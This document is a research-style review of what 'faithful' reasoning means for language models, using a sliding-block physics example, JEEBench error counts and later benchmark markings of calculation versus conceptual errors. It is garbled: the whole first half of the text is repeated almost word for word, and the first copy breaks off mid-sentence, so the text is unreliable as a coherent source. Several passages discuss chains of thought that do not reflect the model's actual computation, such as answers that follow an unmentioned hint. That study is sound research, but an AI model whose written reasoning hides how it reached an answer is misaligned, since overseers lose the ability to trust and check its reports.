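# Faithfulness of language-model reasoning to facts: how errors in recall and application arise, and whether generation can be constrained

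## What it means for a model's reasoning to be faithful

Large language models can write out the solution to a physics or mathematics problem step by step. Researchers use the word "faithful" in different senses to describe this written reasoning. Some mean that it keeps to the facts of the problem, others that it follows the rules of logic, and others that it reflects the computation inside the model that actually produced the answer. A solution can be faithful in one of these senses and unfaithful in another, so a claim that some method makes models "more faithful" is hard to judge without knowing which sense is meant.

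### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Whatever the model has learned about friction, for example, is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and affects the output only by making some tokens more probable than others. No part of this loop looks up a law of physics in a table or checks a sum. If a wrong token is appended, it becomes part of the input for every token after it.

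A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It lets the model record partial results and usually improves its answers. Older models wrote one when prompted to, for instance with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models first write their thinking between an opening and a closing marker, then write the final answer.

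In a problem from a first physics course, a 2 kg block slides along a level floor while someone pulls it horizontally with a force of 10 newtons (N). The coefficient of friction is 0.2, and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is set at 10 m/s². What is the block's acceleration?

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) describes three stages in solving such problems. Retrieval means recalling the laws: net force equals mass times acceleration, and sliding friction equals the coefficient of friction times the normal force, the force with which the floor pushes up on the block. Application, called "grounding" in the paper, means turning those laws into equations for this block. The normal force is 2 × 10 = 20 N, so friction is 0.2 × 20 = 4 N, and 10 − 4 = 2a. Computation is the remaining routine work, which here gives a = 6/2 = 3 m/s².

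Each stage can fail on its own, and each failure leaves a different wrong answer:

| What goes wrong | Working | Answer (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10 − 4)/2 | 3 |
| Retrieval: friction never comes up | 10/2 | 5 |
| Application: friction taken as 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 N, with the mass in place of the normal force | (10 − 0.4)/2 | 4.8 |
| Computation: 10 − 4 = 5 | 5/2 | 2.5 |

The boundaries between these errors are less clear than the table suggests. Suppose a model writes only "friction = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 N". It may have recalled the right law but put in the wrong quantity, which is an application error. Or it may have recalled the wrong law, "friction equals the coefficient times the mass", and applied it correctly, which is a retrieval error. The answer is 4.8 either way, so a marker can tell the two apart only if the model wrote the law down.

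Arora and colleagues checked solutions by GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, for three kinds of error: failing to recall the concepts the problem needs, turning those concepts into the wrong equations, and making mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. They recorded only the first error they noticed in each solution. Their example of the second kind, an application error, comes from chemistry, where GPT-4 had to count the electrons left over on the bromine atom in BrF₅. It started correctly from bromine's seven outer electrons, then subtracted ten for the five bonds and got minus three. Bromine supplies only one electron to each bond, which leaves two.

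### The question from 2023

Those solutions came from JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that Arora and colleagues took from eight years of the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. GPT-4 scored below 40% even with the best prompting method they tried. They were struck by how uneven its failures were. On many problems the model sketched the correct solution, much as a person would, and on some its reasoning was flawless, yet it also made serious errors in trivial steps. The first error in a solution was most often a missing concept or a faulty computation.

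They then ask whether a language model could be augmented so that its "generation is constrained by faithfulness to a set of facts". Such a system, they say, would reason robustly, which is critical for long tasks. They do not spell out the arithmetic behind this. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, it will solve a five-step problem like the block about 95% of the time and a 200-step problem about 13% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but the calculation shows why an error rate that hardly matters in homework could ruin a long derivation.

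The concern still applies to models newer than GPT-4. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of university exam problems, gave models progressively more of the worked solution and measured how often they finished it correctly. The models were comparatively good at using correct intermediate results once they had them, but were still unreliable at producing those results and keeping track of them over long derivations. In the block example, a model that is given "friction is 4 N" is in a much better position to solve the problem than one that has to calculate the friction itself.

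Arora and colleagues' 2023 question leaves open which set of facts is meant. The word "faithfulness" also needs clarifying. Elsewhere in the same paper, prompted by GPT-4's trouble with simple algebra, they ask whether anyone can build language models "faithful to mathematical logic", which is a different requirement from keeping to a set of facts.

### Support by the facts

Research on automatic summaries clearly defines the first demand. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. They counted any stretch of words that the article did not support as a hallucination, and found at least one in more than 70% of the summaries.

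By this standard, a true statement can be unfaithful. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but didn't give the year of the election. A system wrote "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, but the model must have got it from its training. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They accepted such additions when background knowledge supported them, but noted that their field had reached no consensus on this. Over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong.

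The block problem also shows that "faithful to the facts" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which facts count. The problem sets g at 10. A model that uses 9.8 has the more accurate figure for the Earth's surface but gets 3.04 instead of 3. Its reasoning is faithful to the facts of the world but not to those of the problem. For an exam question, the sensible set of facts is the values the problem states plus the accepted laws of the subject. For a question about a supplied document, it is the document, even where that conflicts with what the model learned in training.

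Constraining a model to write only true statements may not prevent this kind of error. The solution that leaves out friction may contain almost no unsupported statements. It is true that the mass is 2 kg, that the pull is 10 N, and that net force equals mass times acceleration. The mistake is to treat the pull as the net force, and the model may never write that down if it goes straight to 10/2 = 5. A filter that compared each written statement with a list of approved facts would flag little before the answer, and it would not make the model state the missing law.

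### Logical validity

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tie the word to logic. For them a system reasons faithfully when its underlying computations mirror the textbook definition of validity, and they set that definition out in four parts:

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
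2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is the set of statements available at the start and T is a sequence of steps.
3. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and, in each step, i follows logically from s.

For the block, C holds the problem's data and the two laws. One step selects the friction law, the coefficient 0.2 and the normal force of 20 N, and infers that friction is 4 N. A later step selects the pull of 10 N and the friction of 4 N, and infers a net force of 6 N. If the model writes 5 N instead, the trace is still connected, because both inputs were available, but it is no longer valid. The next step, 5/2 = 2.5, follows correctly from the wrong value, but a single invalid inference makes the whole trace invalid even if every later step is valid.

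None of the four definitions requires C to be true. If the context contains the false law "friction equals the coefficient times the mass", the model can validly infer a friction of 0.4 N, a net force of 9.6 N and an acceleration of 4.8 m/s², even though the answer is wrong. The application error in the table can have the same numbers, but there the law is stated correctly, and a friction of 0.4 N does not follow from it.

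Some researchers separate truth from validity so that a model cannot rely on what it remembers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) does this with invented creatures and rules such as "Every vumpus is a numpus". In one example, InstructGPT has to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly derives "Alex is a dumpus", which is one step from the answer, since the rules state that no dumpus is hot. It then takes a different branch, arrives at "Alex is a numpus", and writes "Numpuses are jompuses", which appears nowhere in the rules. Its next conclusion, that Alex is a jompus, follows validly from that unsupported premise, and its final answer, "True", is wrong.

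The same false sentence can violate either standard, depending on its context. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers score written reasoning, gives the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question supplied the correct year, 1955, the sentence lacks support. If earlier steps established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is an invalid inference. The model has to return to its source to correct the first error and to its own earlier steps to correct the second.

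### Agreement with the process

In research on explaining what models do, a faithful explanation is one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, whether or not that reasoning is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who use this definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as possibly the worst case.

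Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations clearly distinguish this sense of faithfulness from the others. They recommend that people's opinions of an explanation play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people cannot see the model's process and can only report whether the explanation convinces them. They also recommend ignoring whether the model's answer is correct, since its mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Suppose a model ignores friction in a problem where friction matters, and its text reads "the only horizontal force is the pull, so a = 10/2 = 5". The physics is wrong, but the text accurately reports what the model did, so a teacher could use it to see exactly where the solution went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be faithful in every case, and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

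Anyone who reads a chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning assumes that if the text contains "3 × 5 = 15", the model computed that product and will use it in later steps. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls this assumption an implicit contract.

Now suppose the text reads "10 − 4 = 5, so the acceleration is 3". The contract has failed. Half of 5 is 2.5, so the 3 did not come from the 5 by the route on the page. Perhaps the model's internal state carried a 6 all along and the written 5 was a slip. Perhaps the model recalled the answer from a similar problem, or worked it out afresh from the question. The text doesn't settle which. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* gives

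## What it means for a model's reasoning to be faithful

Large language models can write out the solution to a physics or mathematics problem step by step. Researchers disagree about what makes such written reasoning "faithful". Some mean that it keeps to the facts of the problem, others that it follows the rules of logic, and others that it matches the computation inside the model that actually produced the answer. A solution can be faithful in one of these senses and unfaithful in another, so a claim that some method makes models "more faithful" is hard to judge without knowing which sense applies.

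### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. No part of this loop looks up a law of physics in a table or checks a sum. What the model has learned about friction, for example, is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and affects the text only by making some tokens more probable than others. A wrong token, once appended, becomes part of the input for every later token.

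A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It lets the model write down partial results, and it usually improves the answers. Older models wrote one when prompted to, for instance with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe how these models first write their thinking between an opening and a closing marker, and then write the final answer.

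In a problem from a first physics course, a 2 kg block slides along a level floor while someone pulls it horizontally with a force of 10 newtons (N). The coefficient of friction is 0.2, and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is rounded to 10 m/s². What is the block's acceleration?

Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, divide solving such problems into three stages. Retrieval means recalling the laws that net force equals mass times acceleration and that sliding friction equals the coefficient of friction times the normal force (the force with which the floor pushes up on the block). Application, which they call "grounding", means turning those laws into equations for this block. The normal force is 2 × 10 = 20 N, so friction is 0.2 × 20 = 4 N, and 10 − 4 = 2a. Computation is the remaining routine work, which gives a = 6/2 = 3 m/s².

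Each stage can fail on its own, and each failure leaves a different wrong answer:

| What goes wrong | Working | Answer (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10 − 4)/2 | 3 |
| Retrieval: friction never comes up | 10/2 | 5 |
| Application: friction taken as 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 N, with the mass in place of the normal force | (10 − 0.4)/2 | 4.8 |
| Computation: 10 − 4 = 5 | 5/2 | 2.5 |

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Suppose a model writes only "friction = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 N". It may have recalled the right law but put the wrong quantity into it, which is an application error. Or it may have recalled the wrong law, "friction equals the coefficient times the mass", and applied it correctly, which is a retrieval error. Both errors lead to the answer 4.8, so a marker can tell them apart only if the model wrote the law down.

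When Arora and colleagues marked solutions by GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, they checked whether the model brought up the concepts the problem needs, if so whether it turned them into the right equations, and whether the algebra and arithmetic were right. They recorded only the first error they noticed. Their example of an application error comes from chemistry, where GPT-4 had to count the electrons left over on the bromine atom in BrF₅. It started correctly with bromine's seven outer electrons, but then subtracted ten for the five bonds and got minus three. Bromine supplies only one electron to each bond, which leaves two.

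### The question from 2023

Those solutions came from JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that Arora and colleagues took from eight years of the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. GPT-4 scored below 40% even with the best prompting method they tried. On many problems it sketched the correct solution, much as a person would, and on some its reasoning was flawless, but it also made serious errors in trivial steps. The first error in a solution was most often a missing concept or a faulty computation.

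The paper's discussion then considers whether one could augment a language model so that its "generation is constrained by faithfulness to a set of facts". It says that such a system would reason robustly, which is critical for long tasks. It doesn't spell out the argument, but the concern is probably that errors compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it will solve a five-step problem like the block about 95% of the time and a 200-step problem about 13% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one, and both assumptions are open to doubt. Still, it shows why an error rate that hardly matters in homework could ruin a long derivation.

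The concern also applies to models newer than GPT-4. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, gave models progressively more of the worked solution and measured how often they reached the right final answer. The models were comparatively good at using correct intermediate results they were given, but unreliable at producing such results and keeping track of them over long derivations. In the block example, a model that is told "friction is 4 N" is much more likely to solve the problem than one that has to work out the friction itself.

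Arora and colleagues don't specify the set of facts in their 2023 question, and the word "faithfulness" also needs defining. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4's trouble with simple algebra leads them to ask whether anyone can build language models "faithful to mathematical logic". That is a different requirement from keeping to a set of facts.

### Support by the facts

In research on automatic summaries, being faithful to a set of facts means saying only what those facts support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. Any words that the article did not support counted as hallucinated, and more than 70% of the summaries contained some.

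By this standard a true statement can be unfaithful. One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but did not give the year of the election. A system wrote "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, but it came from the model's training. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. They were willing to accept such additions when background knowledge supported them, but noted that their field had reached no consensus on this. However, over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the articles was wrong.

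The block problem also shows that "faithful to the facts" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which facts. The problem sets g at 10. A model that uses 9.8, which is more accurate for the surface of the Earth, gets 3.04 instead of 3. Its reasoning is faithful to the facts of the world but not to those of the problem. For an exam question, the sensible facts to use are the values the problem states and the accepted laws of the subject. For a question about a supplied document, they are the contents of the document, even where the model's training suggests a different answer.

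The solution that leaves out friction may contain almost no unsupported statements, which makes its error hard to prevent by constraining generation. It correctly states that the mass is 2 kg, the pull is 10 N, and net force equals mass times acceleration. The mistake is to treat the pull as the net force, and the model may never write that down if it goes straight to 10/2 = 5. A filter that compared each written statement with a list of approved facts would flag little before the answer, and it would not supply the missing law.

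### Logical validity

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tie the word to logic. For them a system reasons faithfully when its underlying computations mirror the standard definition of validity, and they set that definition out in four parts:

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
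2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is the set of statements available at the start and T is a sequence of steps.
3. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and, in each step, i follows logically from s.

For the block, C holds the data of the problem and the two laws. One step selects the friction law, the coefficient 0.2 and the normal force of 20 N, and infers that friction is 4 N. A later step selects the pull of 10 N and the friction of 4 N, and infers a net force of 6 N. If the model writes 5 N instead, the trace is still connected, because both inputs were available, but it is no longer valid. The next step, 5/2 = 2.5, follows correctly from the 5 N, but one invalid inference makes the whole trace invalid even if every later inference is valid.

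The four definitions don't require C to be true. If the context contains the false law "friction equals the coefficient times the mass", the model can validly infer a friction of 0.4 N, a net force of 9.6 N and an acceleration of 4.8 m/s², even though the answer is wrong. The application error in the table can produce the same numbers, but there the model has written the correct law, and a friction of 0.4 N does not follow from it.

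Some researchers deliberately separate truth from validity so that a model cannot rely on recalled facts. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) does this with invented creatures and rules such as "Every vumpus is a numpus". In one example, the model InstructGPT is asked whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly derives "Alex is a dumpus", which is one step from the answer because the rules state that no dumpus is hot. It then follows a different branch to "Alex is a numpus" and writes "Numpuses are jompuses", which appears nowhere in the rules. Its next conclusion, that Alex is a jompus, follows from this invented premise, and its final answer, "True", is wrong.

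A false sentence can violate either standard, depending on its context. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers score written reasoning, gives the example of the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question supplied the correct year, 1955, the claim lacks support. If instead the earlier steps established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the claim is an invalid inference. The model has to correct the first error by returning to its source and the second by rechecking its own reasoning.

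### Agreement with the process

In research on explaining what models do, an explanation can be faithful even if the model's prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its forecast, which they regard as possibly the worst case.

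Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations separate this sense from the others. Measures of faithfulness should not depend on people's opinion of an explanation, because people cannot see the model's process and can only report whether the account convinces them. Nor should they depend on whether the answer is correct, since one wants to explain a model's mistakes as much as its successes. If a model really does ignore friction and writes "the only horizontal force is the pull, so a = 10/2 = 5", the text accurately reports what happened even though the physics is false. This would help a teacher see exactly where the solution went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, and argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

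Anyone who reads a chain of thought as a record of the model's computation assumes, for example, that if the text contains "3 × 5 = 15", the model computed that product and will build on it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls this assumption an implicit contract.

Now suppose the text reads "10 − 4 = 5, so the acceleration is 3". This reasoning is not faithful, because half of 5 is 2.5, so the model did not get 3 from the written 5 by the steps shown. Its internal state may have held a 6 all along, with the written 5 a slip, or it may have recalled the answer from a similar problem or worked it out afresh from the question. We can't tell which from the text. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The written reasoning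 has 55 − 40 = 10, then adds a "$5 adjustment" that nothing in the problem supports, and gives the correct profit of $15.

Researchers can produce many such mismatches by planting errors. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in a model's own correct working and let the model continue. When they raised a number by 1 in working for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Claude 3 Opus still reached the right answer 68% of the time but visibly repaired the error in under 3% of cases. GPT-4 reached the right answer 79% of the time and visibly repaired the error in 51% of cases. Phan and colleagues (2026) planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the thinking of reasoning models. Three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer while leaving the error uncorrected in their thinking in 55 to 78% of the GSM8K cases.

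Right answers follow wrong thinking much less often without planted errors. In unaltered runs of the same R1 models, this happened on at most 1.9% of all GSM8K problems. A fairer comparison counts only the runs whose thinking ended in a wrong result, and roughly 7 to 11% of those still gave the right answer. Difficulty probably explains some of the remaining gap, because planted errors can land in problems that are easy for the model, whereas its own errors tend to occur in hard ones. The planted errors show that a model's answer can differ from the result in its written reasoning, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

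A right answer after a false step is also weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it looks. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were right and free of error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24, about one in six of the right answers, had a right answer with an error in the reasoning. But some of those 24 texts may report the model's process accurately. For example, if a model takes 0.2 × 20 to be 5 and then 10 − 5 to be 6, the two errors cancel and it still gets the right acceleration, 3. A text that includes both errors is faithful to the model's process, even though the argument is invalid.

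In the opposite case, the written reasoning is correct but the model didn't use it, which can't be detected from the text alone. A model could recall that the answer is 3 and then write out the textbook derivation as a justification, with every line true and valid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a difference between sufficiency and necessity. A text is sufficient if it contains the information needed to reach the answer. It may still not be necessary, because the model may have gone straight from the question to the answer without using it. One symptom is a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

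### How papers in 2026 use the word

Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" was used in two senses. One is consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which combines support and validity, and the other is accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. Later papers still use the word differently. *FACT-E* (2026) uses it for the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses it for how the information moving through a model's internal states relates to the visible text. A high score on one of these measures is very weak evidence of a high score on the other.

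In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness, where the text reflects the computations that caused the answer, from observable faithfulness, where the text is logically valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. They aim for observable faithfulness because they can evaluate and improve the text at that level. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice for questions about supplied documents, asking that the reasoning be internally consistent and supported by the cited passages.

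The 2023 question is also about observable faithfulness. Arora and colleagues wanted the right laws, correctly applied, and sound algebra, which a text can have without accurately recording the model's inner workings. The process still matters to their question because a constraint on generation acts on what the model writes. Correcting "friction = 0.4 N" to "friction = 4 N" should change the answer from 4.8 to 3 if the answer depends on the written steps, but the answer could stay at 4.8 if the model reaches it some other way.

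## Which errors experts find when they mark models' solutions

Arora and colleagues arrived at their question about faithfulness by marking GPT-4's step-by-step solutions to a random 100 of the 515 JEEBench problems. They did this by hand and noted the first error they saw in each solution. The kind of error matters because a store of trusted facts could help a model that fails to recall a law, but not one that can't expand a bracket. Other researchers have since marked newer models' solutions in much the same way, and they disagree about which kind of error is more common.

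### The 100 solutions from 2023

Twenty of the solutions had no errors. The first error was a retrieval failure in 34, a computation error in 30, an application error in 15, and a misreading of the question by GPT-4 in one.

One retrieval failure concerned the differential equation dy/dx = y²/(x² + xy + 4x + 2y + 4). GPT-4 wrote that no general method exists for such equations and looked for a particular solution. The denominator factors into (x + 2)(x + 2 + y), and the standard substitution y = v(x + 2) then makes the equation easy to integrate. The paper's example of a computation error is more basic. GPT-4 squared 2 − 4y² and got 4 − 8y² instead of 4 − 16y² + 16y⁴.

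The counts of 34 and 30 suggest that retrieval and computation gave GPT-4 about equal trouble. This is misleading, because a solver usually needs the concepts before it has anything to compute, so a solution that fails at retrieval never puts the model's algebra to a fair test. If we assume that every solution went through the stages in order, the same counts give a failure rate for each stage:

| Stage | Solutions that reached it | Failed there | Failure rate |
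|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 99 | 34 | 34% |
| Application | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Computation | 50 | 30 | 60% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 was much more likely to fail at computation, when it reached that stage, than at retrieval. If GPT-4 had been given every concept it needed and its later failure rates had stayed the same, about 30 of the 100 solutions would have been free of errors instead of 20. Flawless computation would have raised the number to 50. The estimate of 30 may be too high, because real solutions mix the stages and the problems where GPT-4 missed a concept were probably harder than the rest.

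Checking only the final answers would have missed some of these errors. GPT-4 got the right answer on 27 of the 100 problems, but its reasoning was wrong in 7 of those 27. More than half of JEEBench is multiple choice, so a faulty solution can still reach the right option by chance.

Since GPT-4 made so many computation errors, Arora and colleagues gave a slightly later version of it a calculator, in the form of functions for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its score on JEEBench, where 1 is full marks, fell from 0.303 to 0.274. GPT-4 sometimes called functions that didn't exist or passed them invalid inputs. A calculator also couldn't help with most of its computation errors, because GPT-4 was already quite accurate at arithmetic with small numbers and mostly made mistakes in symbolic manipulation, like the square above. A computer algebra system could have done that square.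 Arora and colleagues left such systems out because they would also do the integration that the exam is meant to test, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether outside computation can help.

They also asked a second instance of GPT-4 to find and correct any errors in the first one's solutions. Of the 80 faulty solutions, it corrected 2. It found no errors in 46, identified an error but failed to fix it in 25, and turned something correct into an error in the other 7. It also introduced an error into one of the 20 sound solutions. The score on the whole benchmark fell from 0.350 to 0.339.

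Checking a solution sometimes required little knowledge. The second instance missed one error that it could have caught by recomputing a single ratio, using only the physics already in the solution. In that problem, a sensor above a piece of hot metal displays log₂(P/P₀), where P is the radiated power. It reads 1 at 487 °C, and GPT-4 had to find the reading at 2767 °C. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which rises from 760 to 3040 kelvin, a factor of 4. The power therefore grows by a factor of 4⁴, or 2⁸, and the reading rises by 8, from 1 to 9. GPT-4 used 16⁴ instead of 4⁴ and got 17. The second instance approved the solution and called its calculations accurate.

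### What later markers found

On exam-style problems, newer models mostly make calculation errors. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) builds engineering problems from 150 templates, each a piece of code that generates new versions of a problem with full worked solutions. The team has since tested 2026 models on these problems. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering read each of 137 wrong answers from four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemma 4 26B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. By majority vote, 87 of the answers failed through a calculation error, 23 through a wrong formula or principle, and 13 through a wrong setup or assumption. The experts found no error in 7. Calculation errors were by far the most common even though the experts gave each answer the most fundamental label that applied, so a solution with both a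 wrong formula and a calculation error counted under formulas.

Gull and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment that the 2023 question suggests. They gave the models the governing equations for 405 problems and compared each model's scores with and without them. Only gpt-oss-20b clearly improved, from 0.810 to 0.878, partly because it gave fewer empty responses. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini barely changed. This fits the experts' labels, which found a conceptual fault (an invented fact, a wrong setup or a wrong formula) in 18 of the 40 wrong answers by gpt-oss-20b, compared with 7 of the 39 by GPT-5.4 mini.

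Access to a Python interpreter, which might be expected to prevent slips in calculation, did not detectably improve the score of either Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini. Using it was optional, however, and Claude Sonnet 5 called it on only two thirds of the problems. Thinking helped GPT-5.4 mini much more. The model had produced its 39 wrong answers with thinking off, and when Gull and colleagues turned it on, the score over the full set rose from 0.852 to 0.969. A good part of the model's apparent trouble with calculation therefore seems to have come from answering without thinking first.

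Results on research-level physics are more mixed. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents 106 problems based on published papers in theoretical physics. Of these, 43 change a condition in the original work, so a model has to decide which of the paper's arguments still hold. Five models tried these 43 problems, first unaided and later with Python, algebra software and access to papers. Among problems answered both times, the number of parts that failed through a calculation error fell from 123 to 67, while the number that failed through a conceptual error rose from 70 to 75.

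On the same problems, calculation errors dominated when models had no tools, and conceptual errors were slightly more common when they did. The second round, with tools, also allowed longer thinking and many more turns. Calculation errors fell sharply between the rounds, but conceptual errors barely fell. Qwen3.7-Max went from 50 calculation errors to 16, and from 26 conceptual errors to 24.

One of the conceptual errors can be understood without physics. DeepSeek v4 Pro concluded that three polynomials all shared a single root because each pair of them shared one. That doesn't follow, because the first and second can share the root 1, the first and third ½, and the second and third ¼, with no root common to all three. Algebra software can confirm that each pair shares a root, but the model has to identify that the problem requires a root common to all three.

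In two other benchmarks, conceptual errors were clearly the most common. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 520 mostly graduate-level questions about the physics of solids and liquids. Misuse of a concept or physical model was the largest category for 16 of the 17 models whose errors it classified. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, most often produced broken or unfinished output. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent articles from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks, on which the best of six models scored 44 out of 100. For most of the models, wrong concepts or formulas made up about half of the errors, and calculation errors made up 20 to 30%. All six had a code interpreter, which may have reduced the share of calculation errors.

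The most detailed classification comes from mathematics. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) reviewed by hand 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 Meta model, got wrong, and sorted the errors into 21 classes. The problems came from MATH, a collection that runs from school to early university level. The largest class, with 77 cases, was the use of an inappropriate theorem, meaning the model applied a theorem whose conditions did not hold or mishandled a theorem's conclusion. Misremembered theorems and formulas accounted for only 19 cases.

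This difference matters for the 2023 question. A database of correct theorems would fix the 19 cases, but in the other 77 the model may have used a true theorem where it doesn't apply. To prevent that, a system would have to check each theorem's conditions against the problem.

Llama also often got the problem's conditions wrong, ignoring a stated condition in 53 cases and adding an unstated one in 31. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest number of eggs a collector could have if they have at least 200 and one is left over whether they pack them in twelves or thirteens. Llama correctly worked out that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156, but it ignored the minimum of 200 and answered 157. The correct answer is 313.

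Yoshida and colleagues then added five questions to the prompt, such as whether the model had extracted all the conditions and verified the prerequisites of its theorems. With these, the model solved the egg problem. Over 4,300 test problems, Llama's wrong answers fell only from about 1,111 to 1,079, while those of Qwen3-32B, a newer and smaller model, fell from about 692 to 443. The comparison slightly favours the new prompt because they had found the common errors partly on the same test problems, but the prompt's questions are too general to give away any answers. A reminder to check the conditions seems to be of limited help to a model that checks them poorly.

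### Why the counts disagree

The main figures side by side:

| Marking | Who assigned the labels | Material | Concepts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | The authors | 100 solutions by GPT-4 | 34 | 30 |
| Gull and colleagues | Three experts per answer | 137 wrong answers, four models | 39 | 87 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *PHYRD*, unaided | Not stated | 209 answers, five models | 70 | 123 |
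| The same, with tools | Not stated | 209 answers, five models | 75 | 67 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | The authors | 583 wrong answers, one model | 32 | 135 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrong answers, 17 models | 3,763 | 1,672 |

Difficulty explains part of the spread. In the engineering problems, calculation errors accounted for 88% of the experts' labels on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas rose from 3% to 28%. An easy problem usually calls for one obvious formula, so the model has little to get wrong except the numbers. In the graduate and research questions where conceptual errors were most common, the main difficulty is choosing the right approach.

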